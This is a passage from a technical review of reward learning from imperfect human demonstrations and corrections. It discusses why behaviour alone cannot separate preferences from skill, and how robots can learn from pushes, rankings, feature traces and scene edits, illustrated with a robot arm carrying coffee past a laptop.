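More demonstrations make this worse. If the owner takes the short route again, the mistaken learner's belief in A drops to 0.004. A learner that starts with even odds on whether the owner can steer at all does better. Its belief in A falls from 0.5 to 0.38 after one demonstration, then slowly rises back towards 0.5 as the owner repeats the route, since a B who could steer would sometimes pick a different one. Allowing for limited skill therefore prevents a false conclusion, but the learner still can't tell whether the owner is A or B.

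### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases:

policy = planner(reward function)

Someone who watches the person learns the policy, which leaves two unknowns. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. The short route over the laptop is therefore compatible with all of these owners:

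- one who doesn't mind the laptop and steers well
- one who minds the laptop and can't steer
- one who wants nothing and moves the arm that way regardless
- one who likes long journeys and always picks the worst option available

The last owner's rewards are B's with the signs reversed. Whatever policy a machine adopts based on this evidence, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

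Watching the person in more environments doesn't settle whether a demonstration shows limited skill or a preference. Cao and colleagues could determine the reward from two environments because they already knew how the demonstrator's choices depended on it. When the person's skill is in question, that dependence is unknown.

An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and show in three steps that it doesn't help:

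1. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate the policy, because one only has to run the planner on the reward function. So the policy can't need a much longer program than the simplest pair.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into an absurd pair that fits. One such pair is a person who wants nothing and always acts this way. Another is a person who gets a point for each action they actually take and looks no further ahead.
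3. The absurd pairs are therefore within a few lines of the simplest pair.

Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines of code. So another pair, about as long as the true one, describes a person who wants the opposite and pursues it as badly as possible.

### How much does a learner have to assume?

The argument has a gap, because program length depends on the programming language, and the true pair could be the shortest in a contrived language. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. That requirement seems fair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't let simplicity identify the true pair either.

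They also believe that the true pair of planner and reward is much more complex than the absurd pairs, though they have not proved it. They argue that a realistic planner would have to specify the size of every bias, that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple account of human rationality. Even if this argument is wrong, simplicity can't distinguish a preference from its opposite, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives a pair that predicts the same behavior and is about as simple.

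A learner doesn't have to start with no assumptions about what people want or how rational they are. The exponential rule with a positive β, for example, already excludes owners who tend to choose the options they like less. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and call such premises normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

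Extra data can also help, if it comes with an interpretation. In one of their examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that he will probably lose. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two wishes are opposites here, but both lead her to call. Seeing the program in Alice's head would reveal which wish she had, but only to a reader who knew what its variables stood for.

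The theorem applies to language as well as demonstrations. Saying "Keep off the laptop" is also an action, and some planner would produce that sentence from a preference for spilt coffee. Language does better in practice because people are more likely to mean what they say than to steer a robot arm well.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner, to test how weak the assumptions about the demonstrator can be. They simulated 12 demonstrators on small grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator made no errors, five had a systematic fault such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The learner saw how each demonstrator behaved on 8,000 grids, inferred the rewards, then used them to plan its own route.

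| What the learner assumes | Share of the best possible reward, average over 12 demonstrators | Actions of the error-free demonstrator predicted on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator makes no errors | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Errors follow the exponential rule | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Nothing about errors, but the rewards are known on 7,000 of the grids | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| The demonstrator is close to error-free, with faults to be learned | 86.4% | 63.6% |
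| Nothing | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. The learner with no assumptions predicted the demonstrator's actions best but recovered almost none of the reward. Learning the demonstrator's faults worked well when the learner was given some of the rewards or when its initial model was of a nearly competent demonstrator.

However, the neural network was a poor planner. When the demonstrator made no errors, the learner obtained 98.1% of the possible reward with an exact planner and 86.9% with the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the demonstrator's faults. Their results support learning the faults more than this conclusion suggests, because the exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all 12 demonstrators and did very badly with some of the noisy ones. The more serious limits are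 that no real people took part and that an owner won't give 8,000 demonstrations of a task.

A fault in a person's reasoning can even be useful if the learner understands it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person backs away from the hole whatever the rewards are, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner which one is larger.

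### Options out of reach

The right assumption about a poor demonstration depends on why it was poor. Four causes come up repeatedly in this research, and the learner needs to know something different for each one.

| Cause | In the coffee example | What the learner must find out elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Options out of reach | The joystick can't produce a detour | Which routes the owner could have shown |
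| Noisy control | The owner's hand slips | How large the slips are, and whether they are random |
| False beliefs | The owner thinks the arm avoids obstacles by itself | What the owner expects each movement of the joystick to do |
| Deliberate teaching | The owner exaggerates the detour to make a point | Whether the owner is teaching or just getting the coffee |

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, study behaviors that a person is unable to demonstrate. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't avoid spilling at least three-quarters of it. A learner that assumes the person could have spilled any amount, including none, infers that they like spilling.

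A robot will rarely have an exact list of the options a person can carry out, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it is safer for the list to be too long or too short. They assume the person always demonstrates the best option they can carry out. If the list is too long, it may include a better option that the person couldn't carry out, and in the worst case the robot becomes certain of the wrong reward. If the list is too short, the worst case is that it contains only the demonstration. Every reward function then explains the demonstration equally well, and the robot learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore recommend erring towards a short list.

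This contradicts Freedman and colleagues, who recommend a long list of options. Which advice is right depends on whether the person could have carried out the best behaviour. If they could, the extra options on a long list do no harm, because the person would have rejected them anyway. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, average regret in this case was −0.04 relative to a learner with the correct list, which is practically zero. If they could not, even a long list that included everything the person could do caused some loss.

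A robot can mistake limited skill for preference if it wrongly assumes that the person considered even one extra option. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and had to show a long one that touched lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It inferred that the person had rejected that route, and its regret was 0.67.

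Jonnavittula and Losey prove that too long a list makes the robot overconfident, and they see the same in simulation, but Freedman and colleagues found that it tended to make the robot underconfident. In the coffee example the robot is overconfident, as Jonnavittula and Losey predict, with a belief of 0.06 when it should be 0.5. Their proof covers only demonstrators who make no errors, so the effect may differ when the learner allows for errors.

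The short list is probably safer for someone with a disability or an awkward joystick, but a robot can't tell from the demonstration whether the person has either. Waiting for the person to reveal their limits takes too long, because people who are trying to teach avoid their worst behaviour. For example, if someone can either tilt the mug or turn it over completely, and β is 5, the chance of seeing it turned over in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

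Jonnavittula and Losey's method therefore invents alternatives that the person could surely have managed. It starts with the demonstrations and adds three kinds of variation:

- the same movement with small random errors
- a similar movement that needs fewer joystick commands
- a similar movement with the joystick held steadier

These alternatives are usually worse than the demonstration, so the demonstration looks like an effort to do well. Suppose the learner in the coffee example adds a clumsier route of length 3 that crosses the laptop twice, which is worth −11 to A and −3 to B. If the owner could have shown only this route or the short one, seeing the short one raises the learner's belief in A from 0.5 to 0.58, so a demonstration that crosses the laptop becomes weak evidence that the owner minds crossing it. But the learner would draw the same conclusion if the owner were a B who steers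 perfectly well.

In one study, ten students each used a two-axis joystick to control a robot arm with seven joints. They had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the arm, stack a marker while the arm shook, and carry coffee with controls that tilted the cup as the arm moved. After three to five demonstrations of each task, this method had lower weight error and regret than a learner that assumed people could demonstrate anything. It also beat a learner that considered only random variations, and participants rated it higher than both.

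The experimenters had made all three tasks impossible to demonstrate properly, so the study shows the benefit of assuming limited skill when the assumption is true. They didn't test how much the same assumption would impair learning from a skilled demonstrator.

### Slips and false beliefs

Researchers usually model noisy control with the exponential rule, using a lower β for less reliable control. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, learners were trained on a demonstrator whose errors followed this rule. A learner that assumed no errors obtained 8.5% of the possible reward, compared with 90.7% for one that assumed the rule. Assuming noise where there was none did less harm, reducing the share from 87.3% to 73.9%.

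But β describes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so persistent errors need a separate explanation. If A can never steer round the laptop, a lower β only delays the wrong conclusion. With β at 0.3, the first demonstration of the short route lowers belief in A to 0.31 instead of 0.06, but after five demonstrations it is down to 0.02.

One such explanation is that the person misunderstands the machine. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people act sensibly given what they expect their actions to do. The method has two stages:

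1. The person attempts several tasks whose rewards the learner already knows. The learner looks for expectations about the machine that would make these attempts sensible.
2. The person attempts a new task with an unknown reward. The learner applies inverse reinforcement learning as usual, but puts the person's expectations in place of the machine's real behaviour.

The first stage needs more than one task. If the learner had watched only attempts to reach one target, it could suppose that the person expects every button to lead there. With several targets, the learner has to find expectations that explain why the person takes different actions in the same place.

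Reddy and colleagues tested their two-stage method on a 7 × 7 grid with a simulated person who had the buttons mixed up, for example pressing "left" when that button moved them down. The method recovered the reward accurately, while standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover it. A method that tried to infer the reward and the person's expectations at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

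Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, with five attempts at each of nine landing sites. Their actions best fit a slower version of the game. For each action, the program then inferred where the player expected to go and chose the thrust that would take them there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

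This is good evidence that the model captures something about real players, but the study measured assistance and didn't try to recover anyone's reward. It also doesn't prove that the players held false beliefs. Slow reactions might make people play as if the game were slower, and Reddy and colleagues mention that players may understand the physics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. For reward learning, the distinction may not matter much, as long as the same simplification carries over to the new task.

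The need for known rewards is a bigger obstacle at home, but an owner could practise by moving the arm to marked spots on the table, where the goal is obvious. If the arm keeps landing left of the mark, the learner can attribute the same drift to the owner's steering when it later watches the coffee demonstration.

### Showing and doing

The demonstrators so far were only trying to perform the task. Someone who knows that a machine is watching may also be trying to teach it, so an inefficient movement can be deliberate. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook teaching a beginner to prepare chicken, who might wash their hands more thoroughly than usual so that the beginner sees that raw chicken shouldn't touch other food.

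They model such a teacher with the same kind of calculation that the Rational Speech Acts model uses for sentences. An observer interprets each trajectory as if the person were simply doing the task, and the teacher picks trajectories that would lead this observer to the right reward function:

P(trajectory | reward function) ∝ (observer's belief in that reward function after the trajectory)^α

The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher prefers informative trajectories. It is unrelated to the α for short-sightedness in the flight-booking model.

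In one experiment, 60 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Half had only to reach the goal, and half had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one direction of approach made the destination clearer. People who were showing a partner approached from that direction in an average of 1.82 of 3 rounds, compared with 1.05 for the others.

The second experiment, with another 60 people, had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, and a yellow tile at the end was worth 10. People doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and sometimes went in loops. The demonstrators revisited a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, and both groups won about the same number of points.

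A standard inverse reinforcement learning program recovered the values of the tiles more accurately when people were showing the task than when they were just doing it, although it had no model of teaching. It helped that extra steps on safe tiles, including loops, carried no penalty, and that the program couldn't give any colour a positive value. That restriction presumably stopped it from concluding that people who circled on orange tiles liked orange. A less restricted learner might conclude that waving the cup is good if its owner waves it about to emphasise how far it is from the laptop.

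*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal learner, which assumes that people are just doing the task, with a pedagogic learner, which assumes that they are teaching. In the paper's example, the learner has to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. A person who may use the grass and is just walking somewhere takes the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher who wants to show that the grass is allowed always walks on it.

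Suppose a learner starts with even odds that walking on the grass is forbidden, then sees someone walking on the pavement. A literal learner raises its belief that grass is forbidden to two-thirds. A pedagogic learner becomes certain of it, because it assumes the person is teaching and would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. If the person was only walking to work, the learner has no basis for that certainty.

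Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations of person and learner always have the same order, from best to worst:

1. a teacher with a pedagogic learner
2. a teacher with a literal learner
3. a person just doing the task with a literal learner
4. a person just doing the task with a pedagogic learner

The proof assumes that each learner responds in the best way to the kind of person it expects, and that teaching helps a literal learner, which treats every demonstration as ordinary behaviour, at least a little. Under these assumptions, a learner that mistakes a lesson for ordinary behaviour does at least as well as one that mistakes ordinary behaviour for a lesson. A designer who doesn't know whether people will be teaching or behaving as usual therefore has a reason to choose the literal learner.

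They then ran both learners on the demonstrations from the coloured tiles. The literal learner identified the right set of safe colours more often than the pedagogic learner with both groups of people. Its lead was not statistically significant with the people who were trying to teach, but theory predicts that the pedagogic learner would do better with that group, as it did with simulated teachers.

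Part of the explanation is that people asked to teach don't always do it. Only 70% of them behaved more like the teaching model than like the model of simply doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal learner's hardly changed. That drop of about ten percentage points isn't enough to put the pedagogic learner behind the literal one, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too.

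A better model of the teachers did not solve the problem either. A model that combined teaching and doing predicted people's movements far better than a model of either alone, but a learner that used it inferred the rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what people want, and Shah and colleagues' table contains an extreme case.

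With language, assuming that the teacher meant to inform worked better, at least for the pragmatic program in the object-collecting game. That program had no full model of the teacher, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it may be safer to assume that a remark is meant to inform than that a movement is. In later work on communicative demonstrations, Ho, Cushman and colleagues say that pauses and exaggerations gain their meaning from a shared understanding that the actor wants to convey something. A robot could establish that understanding with little effort by asking the owner to say when a demonstration begins.

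### A good performance of the wrong thing

Even a skilled demonstrator with accurate beliefs may not want the machine to copy them. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the common assumption that people want a self-driving car to adopt their own style. Participants tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own, although they believed it was how they already drove.

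Limited skill might explain some of this gap, if people brake late because they notice hazards late. The demonstrations could also be accurate evidence about a different reward. People may enjoy speed or trust their own reactions when they drive, but not want a machine to drive them the same way. In that case, correcting for limited skill would not reveal what they want as passengers.

Asking people what they want wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. These results suggest that a person might sincerely tell the car "Drive the way I do" and then dislike how it drives. A description such as "Leave plenty of room" avoids relying on the person's false belief about their own driving, as does letting people ride in each style and choose.

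### Rankings and estimates of expertise

A learner can also get more from poor demonstrations if it knows which ones are better than others. Suppose an owner's three attempts pass 2, 5 and 9 cm from the laptop, all too close. A learner that treats every attempt as nearly optimal would aim for the middle of that range. If someone ranks the 9 cm attempt best and the 2 cm attempt worst, the learner can infer that further is better and try 20 cm.

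*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns from ranked demonstrations. On several video games and simulated robots, it often achieved more than twice the performance of the best demonstration. It tolerated errors in the ranking, and could also learn by watching a beginner improve, treating later attempts as better ones.

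The ranking makes this possible, and it amounts to a set of comparisons. Larian and colleagues' analysis showed that demonstrations alone never rank two inferior trajectories, and T-REX depends on such rankings. But the ranking doesn't show where to stop. The robot can't tell from the three attempts whether 20 cm is better than 60 cm, which might take the cup off the table.

A related method, D-REX, needs no human judge. It adds random noise to the demonstrations and assumes that noisier versions are worse. Jonnavittula and Losey used a modified form of D-REX as the learner that considered only random variations. It came second to their own learner, probably because a person's limitations with a joystick are not random.

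When several people demonstrate the same task, the learner can try to work out who is good at what. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) estimates each person's expertise in each situation while learning the policy. One owner might be good at lifting the cup and another at steering round the laptop, and the learner can copy each person's strengths. The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and up to 60%, and the learned policy could outperform the best demonstrator. However, it produces a policy and not a reward function, so it gives the learner no guidance on what to do when somebody moves the laptop.

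*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) likewise learns a policy. It models each person's behaviour as a mixture of an optimal policy and a suboptimal one, both shared by all the demonstrators, with a weight between 0 and 1 for how much that person uses the optimal policy. As with the twin with reversed signs, we can swap the two policies and subtract each weight from 1, so that 0.8 becomes 0.2, without changing the predicted behaviour. The demonstrations can therefore reveal that people differ, but identifying the experts requires a further assumption.

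*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* still infers reward functions and doesn't require any demonstrator to be an expert. But the method requires knowing how far to loosen the inequalities for each person, because loosening them too little excludes the true reward and loosening them too much excludes almost no rewards.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) returns to the case of competent people using a poor interface, such as a joystick that controls only some of a robot arm's joints at a time. It contrasts its method with T-REX and D-REX, which it describes as recovering near-optimal behaviour already in the data. That description hardly fits T-REX, which far exceeded its best demonstrations, but the methods do make different assumptions. The 2025 method assumes the person is doing as well as the interface allows, and uses the situations they pass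 through to learn how close each one is to the goal. The robot can then look for a faster way there, using movements the person couldn't make.

This works if the person wants only to reach the goal. In the coffee example, the short route makes it easy to infer that the person wants the cup to move towards the owner's hand, but not that they want it to avoid the laptop. Estimates of expertise have the same problem if the whole household uses one bad joystick, because everybody then demonstrates the short route and comparing them can't reveal that any of them wanted a detour.

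## What does a correction reveal, and when does it mislead?

A correction usually takes less skill than a demonstration because the robot does the rest of the task. An owner who can't steer the arm around the laptop from start to finish may still be able to push the arm aside when it heads toward the laptop. But a correction also contains less evidence, and a robot can easily learn the wrong lesson from it.

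### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy and colleagues turn a push into new weights while the robot is still moving. The robot first spreads the push along its planned path, as described earlier, and then compares the features of the two trajectories:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected trajectory − features of the planned one)

Here α is just the size of the step. With the new weights, the robot plans again and carries on.

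Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give a longer account of the method and derive the rule from the exponential choice model. In their derivation, the best new weights w are the ones that maximise

w·(φ of the corrected trajectory − φ of the planned one) − |w − old weights|² ÷ 2α

The first part favours weights under which the corrected trajectory scores much higher than the planned one. The second part penalises any departure from the old weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update. The derivation approximates the sum over all the trajectories the person might have wanted, so a given change in features moves the weights by the same amount whether or not the old weights already explained the push.

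In the first coffee example, the direct path had a closeness to the laptop of 2 and a length of 1, and the detour had a closeness of 0 and a length of 2. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of −1 on length and 0 on closeness, so it sets off over the laptop. The owner's push, spread along the path, produces a trajectory with a closeness of 0.8 and a length of 1.3. With α = 0.5, the closeness weight moves from 0 to 0.5 × (0.8 − 2), or −0.6. The length weight would also move, to −0.85, but Losey and colleagues hold it fixed in their simulations, so it stays at −1 here. The direct path now totals −2.2 and the detour −2, so the robot takes the detour and the owner has no reason to push again.

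The owner's true closeness weight is −3, but the robot's estimate will stay at −0.6 as long as the scene stays the same. If someone moves a chair and lengthens the detour from 2 to 3, the robot will move over the laptop again. A second push with the same effect on closeness would lower the estimate to −1.2, which is just enough to make the robot take the longer detour.

The update rule loses little accuracy compared with exact Bayesian learning, at least in a very simple test. In a simulation where the weight could take only two values, the rule had a normalized regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for an exact Bayesian learner. In another simulation, Losey and colleagues compared the rule with a robot that bends its path after each push but never changes its weights. The robot that learned kept clear of the laptop by itself after four corrections, while the other still needed correcting at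 the seventh.

Bajcsy and colleagues also tried the method on ten people. In each task, a robot arm carrying a cup made one mistake: it tilted the cup, held it too high, or took it over a laptop. Participants saw both the wrong trajectory and the desired one beforehand. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that gave way when pushed and then went back to its old path. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force, spent less time pushing and got trajectories closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 for the learning robot and 1.7 for the other. They didn't find the learning robot more predictable, though, and one participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

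A robot that can't learn is a weak baseline. More importantly, each task had only one unknown weight, so the learning robot never had to work out which feature a push was about.

### Visible behaviour and local improvement

A correction responds to behaviour the person can see, so the robot knows that the person rejected at least one option, which is what it was doing at the time. When the robot learns from a demonstration, it has to guess which alternatives the person rejected.

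The person also doesn't need to know the best trajectory, only a better one. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc et al., 2025) reduces a correction to only a direction, such as "more to the left", and trains a neural network to adjust the robot's actions accordingly. When used to adapt an existing policy in simulation, these directions were about as efficient, per piece of feedback, as corrections that gave the best action. The method changes actions and doesn't infer a reward, but the result suggests that much of a correction's value is in its direction.

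A correction leaves out anything the robot already did acceptably. If the arm keeps the cup upright from the start, nobody corrects the tilt, and the weight on tilt stays at the designer's guess. An owner's demonstration would at least show the cup upright, and a learner could contrast that with the tilted cups the owner might have shown.

When the owner doesn't push the robot, the update rule leaves the weights unchanged because there is no difference in features. The robot could instead treat the absence of a push as approval, but that would be risky because pushing takes effort. An owner who would gain one point from a better path but lose two from the effort of pushing leaves the robot alone. Weights learned from corrections therefore combine what annoyed the owner enough to act with what the designer assumed.

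### One push, several features

An owner who presses the arm down towards the table will probably also turn its wrist a little. The update rule above, which Losey and colleagues call all-at-once learning, treats both changes as intended. Suppose the push changes the height feature by 0.4 and the tilt feature by 0.3. With α = 0.5, the height weight moves by 0.2, as the owner wanted, but the tilt weight also moves by 0.15, a change the owner will have to undo.

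Their alternative, one-at-a-time learning, assumes that each push is about a single feature. It scales the features so that their changes are comparable, then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In this example, only the height weight would change. But if the wrist had turned further and changed tilt by 0.5, the robot would have updated only the tilt weight and learned nothing about height.

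In simulation, both rules gave the same result when the person corrected perfectly. A clumsy person, who tended to pull the cup towards their own body while lowering it, had to correct the all-at-once robot in an average of 5.24 time steps and the one-at-a-time robot in 3.56.

Twelve people then used both rules on a real robot arm. It held the cup too high in one task, and both too high and at the wrong angle in the other.

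| One-at-a-time compared with all-at-once | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of the final weights with the true ones | No significant difference | Better |
| Height on the final learned trajectory | Worse | Better |
| Tilt on the final learned trajectory | Better | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

Losey and colleagues were surprised that the cup's height was worse in the simpler task. Perhaps some pushes turned the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot ignored the lowering, which was the part that mattered.

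Participants reported less need to undo things with the one-at-a-time robot. But they used about as much force and time as with the other robot, and the movements it actually made had about the same regret overall. People seem to have steered both robots to a similar result, regardless of what the robots learned. Better weights would presumably help on a later task, when nobody is pushing the robot, but the study didn't include one. Participants also knew which rule the robot was using, and some may have adjusted their pushes to suit it.

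### Pushes that prepare for other pushes

Both rules treat each push as a separate event. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where this fails. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. The owner can push only one arm at a time, so the first push towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag. Pushing the other arm then restores its shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone concludes that the owner doesn't mind the bag being squeezed or stretched.

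As a rough example, suppose each push moves one arm one step towards the right side and earns 1 point. A careful owner loses 2 points for each step the arms are out of line, while a careless owner loses nothing. At each turn the owner can push either arm or do nothing. β is 1, and at the start the robot considers the owner equally likely to be careful or careless. The owner pushes one arm and then the other.

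| How the robot interprets the pushes | Belief that the owner is careful |
|---|---|
| First push only | 0.33 |
| Both pushes, each judged separately | 0.53 |
| Both pushes, judged as one sequence | 0.65 |

No single push helps a careful owner, so the first push looks like a mistake on its own, but the two together look like the best available plan.

Li and colleagues' method scores a whole sequence of pushes by adding up the reward of the trajectory after each push, giving earlier ones less weight, and subtracting the effort of pushing. For each candidate reward function, the robot calculates in advance the highest score that any sequence with the same number of pushes could reach. The closer the score of the person's pushes is to that maximum, the more probable the candidate.

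Nine people corrected the two arms in five trials each, and the robot had to identify the right reward function from three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it interpreted the pushes as a sequence and 31% when it interpreted each push separately, which is no better than guessing. In some trials, the robot that interpreted pushes separately favoured the right candidate at first but stopped favouring it as more pushes arrived.

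A third learner looked only at the final trajectory, after all the pushes, and was right 53% of the time. This learner can't help during the task, and even the final trajectory was a compromise here, because the owner never had both arms correctly positioned for the whole motion. In an online version with 15 people, the final trajectory was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot to correct, but much less informative when there were two. The problem may therefore be minor for a single arm carrying coffee. The remedy also requires the robot to compute a maximum in advance for every candidate reward function, which is easy with three candidates and much harder with continuous weights.

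### When the robot lacks the feature

In the examples so far, the robot has had a feature for whatever the owner cared about. If it has no feature for distance to the owner's body, no choice of weights can represent "Keep hot coffee away from me", and an ordinary learner will attribute the push to the features it does have.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tests a way to detect this. The method estimates the rationality parameter β along with the weights. If some set of weights explains the person's behaviour well, the estimate of β is high. If the person looks erratic under every set of weights, the estimate is low, which suggests that the robot's model is missing something. The method fixes the overall size of the weights, because doubling them all and halving β would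 predict the same behaviour.

In the demonstrations, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop.

| What people were trying to show | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
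| Keep away from my body | No | No clear preference, with the lowest β |
| Keep away from my body, with the person in a different place | No | From some demonstrations, that the laptop matters, with high β |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

The third case is the dangerous one because the robot became confident of something nobody had meant. This happened because some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. Other participants took the shortest path past their body and ignored the laptop, so pooling all 12 demonstrations brought β back down. A robot with a single owner who always takes the same path would have no differing demonstrations to lower β.

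The fourth case shows that a low β doesn't necessarily mean a feature is missing. The designers had defined closeness to the table as a sum over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowers the cup to the tabletop immediately and then slides it along. Most people lowered it gradually, as they normally would, and the robot rated their demonstrations as poor. Estimating β therefore can't settle the previous section's question of whether the person lacks skill or wants something else, and the designers' formula may also be at fault.

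Corrections happen too fast for the full calculation, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut, extending *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which dealt with corrections alone. The robot compares the force of the push with the smallest force that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k ÷ (2λ × (actual force² − smallest sufficient force²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose the owner applies a force of 10 and the cup moves closer to the table. If a straight downward push would have needed a force of 9, the squares differ by 19. If it would have needed only 2, they differ by 96, and the estimate of β is five times lower. In the second case, most of the owner's effort went into something other than height, perhaps into straightening the cup. The robot then shrinks its update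 in proportion to the probability that none of its features explains the push.

Another 12 people each gave single corrections to an arm that did not learn. Estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. When the robot lacked that feature, the corrections still changed the known features appreciably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned incorrectly.

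In a further study, 12 participants corrected a robot that was learning as it moved. The cautious method had significantly lower regret than the standard one when the relevant feature was missing, and the two did not differ significantly when it was present. In the survey, the methods differed significantly in unintended learning, but not in whether the robot understood the task or completed it as participants wanted. That makes sense, because the cautious robot avoids learning something false about height but still doesn't learn that cups should be upright.

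These experiments don't show which channel is better at exposing a missing feature, because the demonstrations went through a much fuller calculation than the pushes and the robot had different features to choose from in each case. Either channel can fail when the missing feature varies with a known one.

### Showing the robot what it is missing

Once a robot detects that it may be missing a feature, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) has the person demonstrate the feature itself, because more demonstrations of the task might not reveal it. The person does this with a movement called a feature trace. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person places the robot's arm directly over the laptop and guides it away until closeness no longer matters.

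The robot trains a neural network to give each position a value that falls steadily along the trace. The network also learns to give the starting points of different traces about the same value, and likewise their end points. The training compares every pair of positions in a trace, so a trace through ten positions provides 45 comparisons, all about one feature. The robot then adds the new feature to its reward function and can learn its weight as usual.

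In tests with a real arm and a user study in simulation, this method needed less data than learning a reward from full demonstrations with a deep neural network, and the result generalised better. But the person has to realise what the robot is missing and be able to isolate it by moving the arm. They also have to put the robot in the situation they want it to avoid, which risks a spill if the cup is full.

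### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a carefully traced correction can be ambiguous, because an arm that moves away from a laptop may also move away from the cup beside it and the edge of the table. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person change the scene instead of the robot's motion. The robot replays the same movement while the person shifts the laptop in virtual or augmented reality until the movement is acceptable. The arm's speed, posture and path length stay the same, so none of them can be the reason for the edit.

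An edit can also express preferences that a push on the robot's arm can't. For example, an owner may want a cup on the table kept away from the laptop, but pushing the arm doesn't change the distance between the two objects.

Ngui and colleagues compared the older tracing method with three new models that receive more information about the objects. One, the relational model, works from hand-designed descriptions of where each object is relative to the robot's hand. The other two are graph networks that have to discover such relations themselves. The tests covered three situations, with varying numbers of traces and five random seeds for each number:

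- **A laptop to avoid.** From movements of the robot, all four models eventually learned the feature. From edits to the scene, only the relational model learned it equally well. The graph networks marked far too wide an area as bad, and the older method's inputs didn't contain enough information about the scene.
- **A laptop with a harmless cup beside it.** From movements of the robot, no model worked out that the laptop was the problem. They all learned to avoid the place where the laptop and cup had originally stood. When the edits moved the laptop away, the relational model learned roughly the right feature. The older method still failed.
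- **A laptop to avoid only when carrying an open cup.** Here the teaching consisted of robot movements with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" movements with a closed one. The older method couldn't tell the cups apart. The graph networks came close to zero error for the closed cup.

The second test is good evidence that editing the scene can resolve an ambiguity that moving the robot cannot. But Ngui and colleagues go too far in saying that only the moved object can explain the edit. Moving a laptop also changes its distance from the cup and from the edge of the table, so the robot can infer which object mattered but not necessarily which relation.

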